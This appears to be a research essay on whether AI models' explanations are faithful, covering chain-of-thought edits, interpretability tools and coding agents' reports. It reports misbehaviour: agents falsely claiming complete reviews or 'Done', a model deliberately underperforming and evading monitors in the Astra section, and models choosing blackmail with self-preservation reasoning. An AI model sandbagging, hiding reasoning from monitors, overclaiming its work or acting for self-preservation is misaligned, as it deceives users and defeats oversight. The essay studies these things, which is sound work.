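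Suppose a model has to work out how many rolls a baker has left after baking 3 trays of 12 and selling 10. It writes "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 10 = 26", then answers 26. An experimenter changes the first line to "3 × 12 = 38" and has the model continue from that line. If the model relies on the written steps, it should now answer 28.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind. They cut chains of thought short and made the model answer at once, inserted mistakes, and paraphrased the text. The first two edits gave largely similar results. The model relied on its written reasoning considerably more on some tasks than on others, and by a clear margin most on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). This reliance wasn't strongly correlated with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. One possible explanation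 is that the model relied on the text when it couldn't do the task otherwise. Paraphrasing made little difference, which counted against the idea that the wording carried hidden useful information. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use these edits.

In the bakery example, an answer of 28 would be evidence of causal faithfulness because it follows from the altered line, while an answer of 17 would show only causal dependence. The usual scores don't distinguish between the two. Zaman and Srivastava use a drastic version of the test, replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots and counting the original as faithful if the answer changes at all. But a model might need its chain of thought only for the extra computation its tokens allow, which meaningless tokens can also provide.

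An answer that stays at 26 is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the altered line, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. It may also have done the whole calculation internally before it wrote anything, in which case the original steps could have explanatory faithfulness even though the edit did not change the answer.

### Removing a step from the weights

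Editing the text of a model's reasoning doesn't remove the information stored in its weights. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that Paris is in France, and so visitors to the tower pay in euros. Deleting the step about France may not change the answer, because the model can supply the fact from memory. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead alter the model's weights to erase the information in one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes.

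Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, erasing key steps often changed the answer. The models' new chains of thought also supported different answers, which suggests that the erasure affected more than the final choice. The steps that mattered most in this test didn't closely match the ones people found plausible.

The strict score for a chain of thought is 1 if erasing any single step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) adds a graded score for a chain of T steps:

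ff = (number of steps whose erasure changes the answer) / T.

If two of five steps pass, the strict score is 1 and the graded score is 0.4. The graded score penalises padding, which seems right if a reader assumes every step mattered. But it also penalises redundancy, because a model that could reach the same answer by another route may still give that answer after a step it used is removed.

Unlearning is also imprecise. Training a model to forget that Paris is in France may damage what it knows about Lyon or the euro, and that damage could change the answer. Even if the training removed nothing else, a changed answer would show only that the model relied on that fact. The model might still have combined it with the other facts differently from the way it described.

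### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

People who oversee current models often ask the narrower question of whether a model's chain of thought would reveal its misbehaviour. OpenAI calls this monitorability. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a decrease in monitorability as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

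OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

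OpenAI gives reasons for caution about these results. The results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's alignment evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It takes this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model that can't hide long reasoning would have to write it where a monitor could read it.

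Monitorability differs from faithfulness, but a chain of thought that leaves out a plan to underperform is also unfaithful on the point an overseer cares about most, because it omits a deciding factor. These tests don't measure how accurately Astra explains its ordinary decisions, and a model that can hide its reasons when told to doesn't necessarily do so otherwise. The results do undermine any inference that a model is behaving well because its chain of thought shows no sign of misbehavior. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

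Astra's design has added to the concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once, so a model can do more computation without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead the creation of an industry standard for monitorability.

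### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Because a model's explanation may leave things out, researchers can compare it with what happens inside the network. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for simple arithmetic in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced the calculation with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others as the model produced its answer.

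The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the total roughly. The other worked out the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that indicate a sum ending in 5. Combining the rough total with the final 5 gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

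The model's explanation is consistent with its behaviour, since the schoolbook method gives the same sum, and is right that the answer depended on the digits of both numbers. But it is wrong about how the model computed the sum. It is also unclear what "carry the 1" means here, because the phrase refers to nothing obvious in the traced circuit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

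The comparison is only as reliable as the graph. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such graphs come from a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate the original but build so that its parts are visible. Like the two-lamp robots, the two models might reach the same answers in different ways.

Intervening on the original model reduces this worry. Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a California feature, the original model answered "Sacramento". A misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld treat such interventions as the best available standard for checking an explanation, although each prompt takes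 a lot of human effort and the features still belong to the replacement model.

### Treating an explanation as an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes this kind of check systematic. Geiger and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate steps, proposes which activations correspond to each step, and tests the match by swapping activations between runs.

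Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that it first computes x + y and then adds z. An interchange intervention can test this claim. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and on a source input, 4 + 5 + 9, then reruns the base input with the activations that supposedly hold x + y copied in from the source run. The network should output 12 (9 + 3) if those activations do hold x + y, and may output something else if they don't.

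| What the copied activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y, as claimed | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Only an answer of 12 fits the claim. The experimenter repeats the test with many pairs of inputs, because the network could give the predicted answer for a single pair by luck. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

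One could use the same test on Claude's explanation of how it adds. In 36 + 59 the schoolbook method carries a 1, and in 31 + 52 it carries nothing. If some part of the network holds the carried digit, copying that part's contents from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 95 to 85. If such swaps reliably worked at some place in the network, "carry the 1" would have something to refer to. Failing to find such a place would be weaker evidence, since the experimenter might have looked in the wrong one.

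The method matches activations to the steps they stand for using a rule called an alignment map. This is a problem because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched with any algorithm.

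The three-number sum shows roughly why. Suppose every input produces a distinct pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated map could identify the three numbers from the pattern, add the first two itself, and label the result "x + y". When the experimenter swapped that value, the map could select another pattern that makes the network give the predicted answer. The test would succeed even if the network never computed x + y, because the map had done the adding. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, language models with random weights, which can't do any task, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on sentences where a model has to work out which of two people received something.

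Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which read each step off as a weighted sum of activations. A linear map has little capacity to do the computation itself, so a good match through one is evidence for the explanation. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and a step stored another way would look absent. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better fit. A simple map also doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will fit, since the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied matched contradictory algorithms perfectly. A researcher who chooses a simple map before running the swaps can still refute an explanation or give it some support. A match that appears only after a long search through elaborate maps is much weaker evidence.

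### Turning activations into text

All these tests need someone to propose an explanation first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate one from the activations themselves. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and describes the vector in English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone.

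Training rewards the pair for a close match. With h for the original vector and ĥ for the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean vector),

so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

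This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with unmodified copies, some runs started producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. They therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes after reading snippets of text and imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries.

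Like the decoders that Roy and colleagues criticised, the verbaliser may report information that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of the line suggested a plan to finish on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations, the model ended the couplet on "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time and sometimes in odd sentences.

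That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence because the edit didn't name the answer it produced. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

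In a third case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at that figure instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which takes more resources to produce, supported this hypothesis. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

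NLAs also provide evidence of things that recent models leave out of their written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether any description referred to being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had such a description, and on seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned a test. The rate among ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two out of 50), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. In a blackmail scenario, however, the measure found less awareness than the model had openly written down, apparently because the 50 sampled points mostly missed the relevant sentences.

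### Descriptions that are false and still work

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the text Opus was reading. According to the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, claims about names and other entities 28%, and claims about details 24%. A description for a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

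Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. But a language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, so the descriptions carried a lot of information about the activations despite their unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues note that they checked claims against the source text, and that a claim unsupported there could still be true of the model's processing.

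Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* help to explain this. Training kept text that was useful for reconstruction, whether or not it was true, and removed text that wasn't useful. In one experiment, every summary used for the initial training ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Further training removed the sentence within 100 steps, because a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information. In another, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the initial training. After the full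 training, 99.3% of the resulting NLA's claims were false, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that had started from honest summaries. Even in that NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

These results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a small training set. The false summaries also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each honest summary, which describes that last word, still reached 0.67. Most of the reconstruction may therefore depend on one accurate statement, and the rest of the description could be wrong with little effect.

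Lek and colleagues identify a further problem, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest error the reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, so the expected error is 2. The accurate description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no credit for the information.

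Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so Lek and colleagues accept that it could continue to favour unsupported wording.

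### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the reconstruction criterion itself is the problem, and that a better score wouldn't fix it. They call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. They argue that reconstruction measures only how close one vector is to another, and that a description can identify the right vector while omitting or misstating what the state does, so a good reconstruction can't show that the description is right about the state's role.

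In one example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of the words identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the claim about softening bad news characterises the state by giving its purpose. Someone could delete that claim, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt vector. Changing the state and watching what the model does would tell the three versions apart.

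*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this argument. The judge was an NLA's own reconstructor, a choice that favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and can compare descriptions with the real activation. It ranked an activation's own description above one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

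The words in the descriptions seem to have kept their ordinary meanings, so the descriptions appear to fail because they are inaccurate, not because the two copies share a private code. When an unrelated model reworded them, the loss was only 2.1% of the loss from switching to another activation's description. The experiment is limited because it counts the verbaliser's own text as the true version, though that text is often wrong. It also tests only claims about the conversation, leaving claims about the model's intentions, which overseers care about more, untested.

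There seems to be no published reply to Šekrst and Geld, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper contains material for one, most obviously the steering experiment, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did. If words about a state's role have such effects, the descriptions would seem to capture more than the state's identity. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word picked out a different region of activation space and the reconstructor produced an activation there. They say that the model's behaviour under steering, not the reconstruction score, supported the claim about the state's role. Even then, they say, the state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports the point about wording with a case in which reconstruction depends on how a false claim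 is phrased.

Another possible reply is that the reconstructor starts as a language model that can already process English. If softening bad news and judging social class involve different states, it should usually produce different vectors from the two phrases, and the false one would score worse. So the score probably penalizes false claims about a state's role to some extent, and Šekrst and Geld go too far when they call it "completely insensitive" to such claims. But they concede that such words can change the reconstruction, and Denamganaï's result suggests that the penalty is weak even for claims that anyone could check against the conversation.

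Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could also say that they never treated reconstruction as proof. They present NLAs as a source of hypotheses and check each case study by other means. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this, and direct part of their criticism at the publicity. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement for general readers, promises insight into what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such claims will treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

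Their more serious charge is that NLA descriptions can't be independently checked where people most want to use them. A researcher can look up whether a passage mentions a Korean king, but not whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal. Descriptions mention testing more often during evaluations, which shows that some state tracks the difference, but that state could equally represent how artificial the prompt looks.

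This charge partly conflicts with their proposed remedy, which is to edit the part of a description that characterises the state and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim counts as unverified. If it does, the experimenter can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. An auditor could apply this to a model suspected of behaving better because it is being evaluated, by changing "this is a safety test" to "this is a real user" and checking whether its conduct gets worse. Provided the edit changed nothing else, the result would show whether the state affects how the model behaves when it treats the situation as unmonitored, though not whether the state should be called a "belief".

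## Explanations given by language-model agents while they act

An auditor needs access to a model's activations to steer it in this way, but most people who give work to an agent have only what it writes. This may include a plan, a thought before each tool call and a final report. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of such a system must account for sequences of actions and tool calls as well as the final text.

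Because an agent takes many steps, "why did you do that?" can refer to a single tool call, the plan behind it or the whole run. A coding agent might truthfully explain that it ran the tests because it had just edited a file, but its user might still not know why it edited that file.

The agent may also have lost the information it needs to answer. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it often summarises or deletes earlier steps. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose standard chat format deletes the reasoning behind each action before the next turn. If a user later asked an agent running on one of these models why it had moved a file, it would have to infer the reason from the commands and replies that remained.

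External results can also show that an agent's earlier account was wrong. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a program-repair agent built on GPT-3.5 that wrote at one step that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed, and at the next that the bug was still there. If the second statement was right, the first was wrong about the code, but it could still have faithfully described what the agent was acting on then.

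### What an agent did and why it did it

An agent's account can be faithful to the record of its actions but not to its reasons for them. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, logs each tool call, so anyone with the log can check a claim such as "I ran the tests". Reasons are harder to check. If a delivery robot saw a parcel at nine and went to the blue room at three, its log would show both events but not whether the robot went because it had seen the parcel or because it was on its fixed patrol.

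For some agents, the reasons given in an explanation come from the agent's program. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with belief-desire-intention agents. Programmers write these agents' goals and plans as a tree of options with conditions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. To explain why it didn't use a colleague's card, an algorithm searches the tree and the log and produces the explanation that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Having its own card is a condition in the agent's program, but the preference is partly an inference, because the algorithm assumes that the agent prefers whichever available option it chose.

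A language-model agent has no such tree to search. Its log is good evidence of what it did, but much weaker evidence of why.

### Checking final reports against the log

Agents often misreport even what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to five review tasks each, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. The files for each task fit within every model's reading limit. The researchers counted a file as covered if a tool had returned even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

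In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. In about two thirds of these reports, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in the rest it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The proportions varied between models. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of 100 runs but failed to mention the incompleteness in 54, while Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 and never just failed to mention the incompleteness. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

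These results concern only whether an agent's claims match the record of its actions. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and distinguish it from explanations that omit what led to an answer. An agent could honestly report that it had opened 12 of 40 files and then give a false reason for skipping the others.

Some claims can't be checked against the log alone. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the user's pull request tracked a different branch, in a contributor's copy of the project, so the work was in the wrong place. A reader could confirm the merge, tests and push from the log, but would also have to know what the user wanted to recognize that "Done" was false. Overstated success of this general kind made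 up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that paper.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the logs and final reports of real coding sessions from a collection of 5,851. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. This figure understates how much the reports cover, because each claim could match only one action. "I updated all the tests" would count as one edit even if the agent had made twenty. Some omission is also reasonable, since few users want a list of every file an agent opened.

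Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from the plan it stated before acting, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. They also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. In a sample, the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had found unsupported, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts.

### An explanation built from the log

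If agents' own reports are unreliable, explanations can be built from the log, or execution trace, instead. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that turns the log into a structured report and then into a short narrative.

First, a language model splits the user's goal into separate requirements. If the question is which of two directors was born first, the requirements might be the two birth dates. For each requirement at each step, the method then records three yes-or-no values:

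- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own text or tool inputs contain evidence for it
- whether a tool's output contains evidence for it

Every "yes" must cite an item in the trace, and fixed rules discard citations that don't fit. Four of the eight possible combinations are mismatches. In one, the agent acts as if it knows a birth date that nothing in the trace supports. In the other three, the trace contains the evidence but the agent acts as if it were missing.

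Vineis and colleagues measure the narrative's faithfulness both to the structured report and to the trace itself. A narrative can match its report perfectly and still misdescribe the run if the report is wrong.

They tested the method on 548 traces from three agents that answered questions with the help of tools. For 32 of these traces, a person built a reference report by hand. The researchers scored each generated report by the share of the reference's requirements, counted over all steps, that it got completely right:

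NFI = Σₜ matched(Rₜ^gen, Rₜ^ref) / Σₜ |Rₜ^ref|,

where Rₜ^gen and Rₜ^ref are the requirements in the generated and reference reports at step t. They compared their method with asking a language model to fill in the same report directly, and with asking it to explain the trace without any report. That model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, was also the one behind two of the three agents, so the direct explanations are probably close to what those agents would have written about their own runs.

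| Hypothesis | Result when people judged the output |
|---|---|
| H0: the method's reports match the trace better than directly prompted ones | Average score of 0.816 against 0.061 |
| H1: its narratives are better than direct explanations | Better on faithfulness, completeness, language and overall quality |
| H2: with the same narrator, its reports lead to better narratives than directly prompted reports | Better on everything except language, where the difference was unclear |
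| H3: these advantages hold for all three agents | Yes, in direction, though the groups were small |

People judged 46% of the direct explanations unfaithful to the trace. A language-model judge rated the overall quality of 83% of them positively, while people did so for 22%.

The score of 0.061 makes the directly prompted reports look worse than they were. The scoring was strict, and Vineis and colleagues had designed the complicated form themselves. People still found 87% of the narratives based on those reports at least partly faithful to the trace.

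The method uses what the agent did next to judge whether it treated a requirement as settled, so it does not establish the agent's reasons. Suppose an agent stops searching after finding one director's birth date and names the other director as the elder. The report can correctly include the finding that the agent answered without evidence for the second date. The agent may have remembered that date from training or guessed, and the trace would be the same either way. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can explain only behaviour and evidence that the trace records.

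### Changing an agent's stated reasons

To find out whether an agent acts on its stated reasons, researchers have to change those reasons while it works. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, an agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasionally, a background program reported that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent therefore had to work out each lock's current state from the history, which stayed in its prompt.

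Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason before each action, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it did. But reasoning can help without being an accurate explanation, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out for systems that reason in words before controlling a vehicle.

But in the file task, the content of the reasoning mattered. On identical prompts, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut its violation rate from 49% to 6%, while a row of dots of the same length left it at about 47%. Reasoning from another episode didn't help either, unlike the swapped traces in the maze experiments.

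Mouseli and Moayedi then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The models wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers swapped the reasoning within each pair. Neither model ever moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file was unlocked. The file was still locked in the history, so the reasoning had overridden the history without the memory reset that the DaxDucks experiments needed.

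When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock in the reasoning, the agent's move changed in just one pair. A reader of "this file is unlocked, so I'll move it" would take the first half as the reason, but the agent seems to have acted on the second half. The first half may still be true, because the model may have already used the lock's state to form its plan, in which case editing the statement afterwards would no longer matter.

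Researchers could test this by changing the statement and having the model regenerate everything after it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes such a procedure, which replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. If the answer doesn't change, the result is as ambiguous as when researchers edit the reasoning behind a single answer.

In an exception to the swap results, Qwen3.5-9B hardly followed the swapped reasoning when the background program had switched the lock once since the start, though Qwen3-8B still did. Both models come from the same developer and are much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the effect may not be the same size in those.

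Another reason for caution is that an agent may settle on an action before it finishes giving its reasons. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their grid-world agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Where the researchers could identify a sentence that committed to a move, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Reasons given after the preference settled may describe the decision accurately, but they came too late to change the agent's preference.

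*Thought Branches* (2025) tested whether models' statements about self-preservation affected their decisions to blackmail. In a test scenario, models with access to compromising information sometimes decided on blackmail, and their reasoning included such statements. The researchers removed these statements and had the models continue from there, repeating this if the idea came back. It usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing it barely changed the probability of blackmail (the Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003).

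*Thought Branches* concludes that the agent's sentences about self-preservation work more like rationalisations after the fact than causes of the blackmail. That is a fair conclusion about the sentences, but removing them wouldn't reveal a tendency towards self-preservation stored in the network's weights. The experiment does show that an overseer couldn't prevent the blackmail just by deleting those sentences.

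### Notes that go out of date

An agent's earlier explanations can also help cause its later actions if they stay in its prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi selected cases where an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then had the background program lock it. Qwen3-8B, choosing its next command without new reasoning, moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases. When the researchers deleted its notes, it did so in only 10. If the agent then said that it had moved the file because the file was unlocked, it would be wrong about the file but might still be correctly reporting why it acted.

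New reasoning reduced the 31 cases to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had also changed earlier in the history. Numbering the announcements and adding a line explaining that each was a separate event roughly halved such errors, which suggests that the agent had been confusing the announcements with one another.

Asking an agent what it knows doesn't necessarily reveal what it acted on. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could report almost perfectly whether a file was locked if the file's status hadn't changed since the prompt last stated it. Yet 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files that the prompt had last described as locked and whose status hadn't changed since. When Mouseli and Moayedi copied activations between the locked and unlocked versions of a history, they found that the answer and the action depended on different parts of the prompt. If a user asked the agent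 whether it knew a file was locked, its answer could therefore be correct about the file but have little to do with why the agent moved it.

One remedy is to have a tool make the final decision instead of the model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited the checklists and rubrics that models fill in before a decision, and tested whether the decision changed to match. Stronger instructions reduced the mismatch only a little, but giving the models a tool reduced it substantially. If a tool computes the decision from the checklist, anyone can see how the checklist led to the decision, but not why the model ticked each box.

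### Reports of strain on an impossible task

The statements discussed so far concern files, locks and plans, which an experimenter can check against something outside the model. Agents also describe their own states, such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm frustrated", and may give these as reasons for changing course. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested such reports by changing the wording of an agent's context without changing its task.

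The agents had to submit data until a validation system accepted it. The system rejected every submission, each time for a new reason, and nobody told the agents that success was impossible. With each tool call, they had to describe their current processing state in a few words and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

They also had a second tool. According to its description, they should use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain", and it would return them to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete and the system was back to baseline. A control group had a tool that reported in neutral terms that all services were running normally.

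Szeider ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ten times each in five conditions, and no submission succeeded in any of the 200 runs. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it used the second tool to the rating at its next call. Across the four models, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after use of the relief tool. Other groups of runs had only the relief description, only the relief reply, or both with an instruction to ignore the wording.

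| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief description only | Relief reply only | Relief tool, told to ignore the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | Too few uses to compare |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

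GPT-5.1's rating could not fall as far, because its average when it used the relief tool was only 2.08, compared with 4.00 or more for the others. With the relief description alone, the average change across all four models was −1.29, and Szeider concludes that the description was the main cause. The evidence for this is uneven, since for Gemini the reply alone had about the same effect. The supposedly neutral texts also mentioned a reset or a "fresh start", so neither version fully removed the suggestion.

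Another difficulty is that the agents chose when to use the tools. If they used the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Szeider replies that the agents also chose when to use the neutral tool, and their ratings fell less after it. But only the relief tool's description advised them to use it under strain. Running the tool at random moments would remove this problem. The effect lasted, however, which counts against a brief peak in the ratings as the whole explanation. Five calls later, Claude Opus 4.5's average rating was still 2.67, down from 4.00.

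### Unfaithful reports or a state that wording can change

Szeider's test assumes that a faithful report should stay the same if only the wording around the agent changes. This assumption is reasonable for a report about the task, but less obviously so for a report about the agent's processing, since the wording is part of what the agent processes.

Szeider recognises this and leaves two interpretations open. The models may have written what the description led a reader to expect without any change in their internal states, in which case the reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed an internal state that the models then reported accurately. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be reporting accurately, because the expectation of relief may have reduced the pain.

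Either way, a lower rating is not evidence that the task is going better. Szeider suggests the same test for reports of confidence. If a "calibration complete" message makes an agent more confident without changing anything else, developers shouldn't use that confidence to decide when a person needs to step in.

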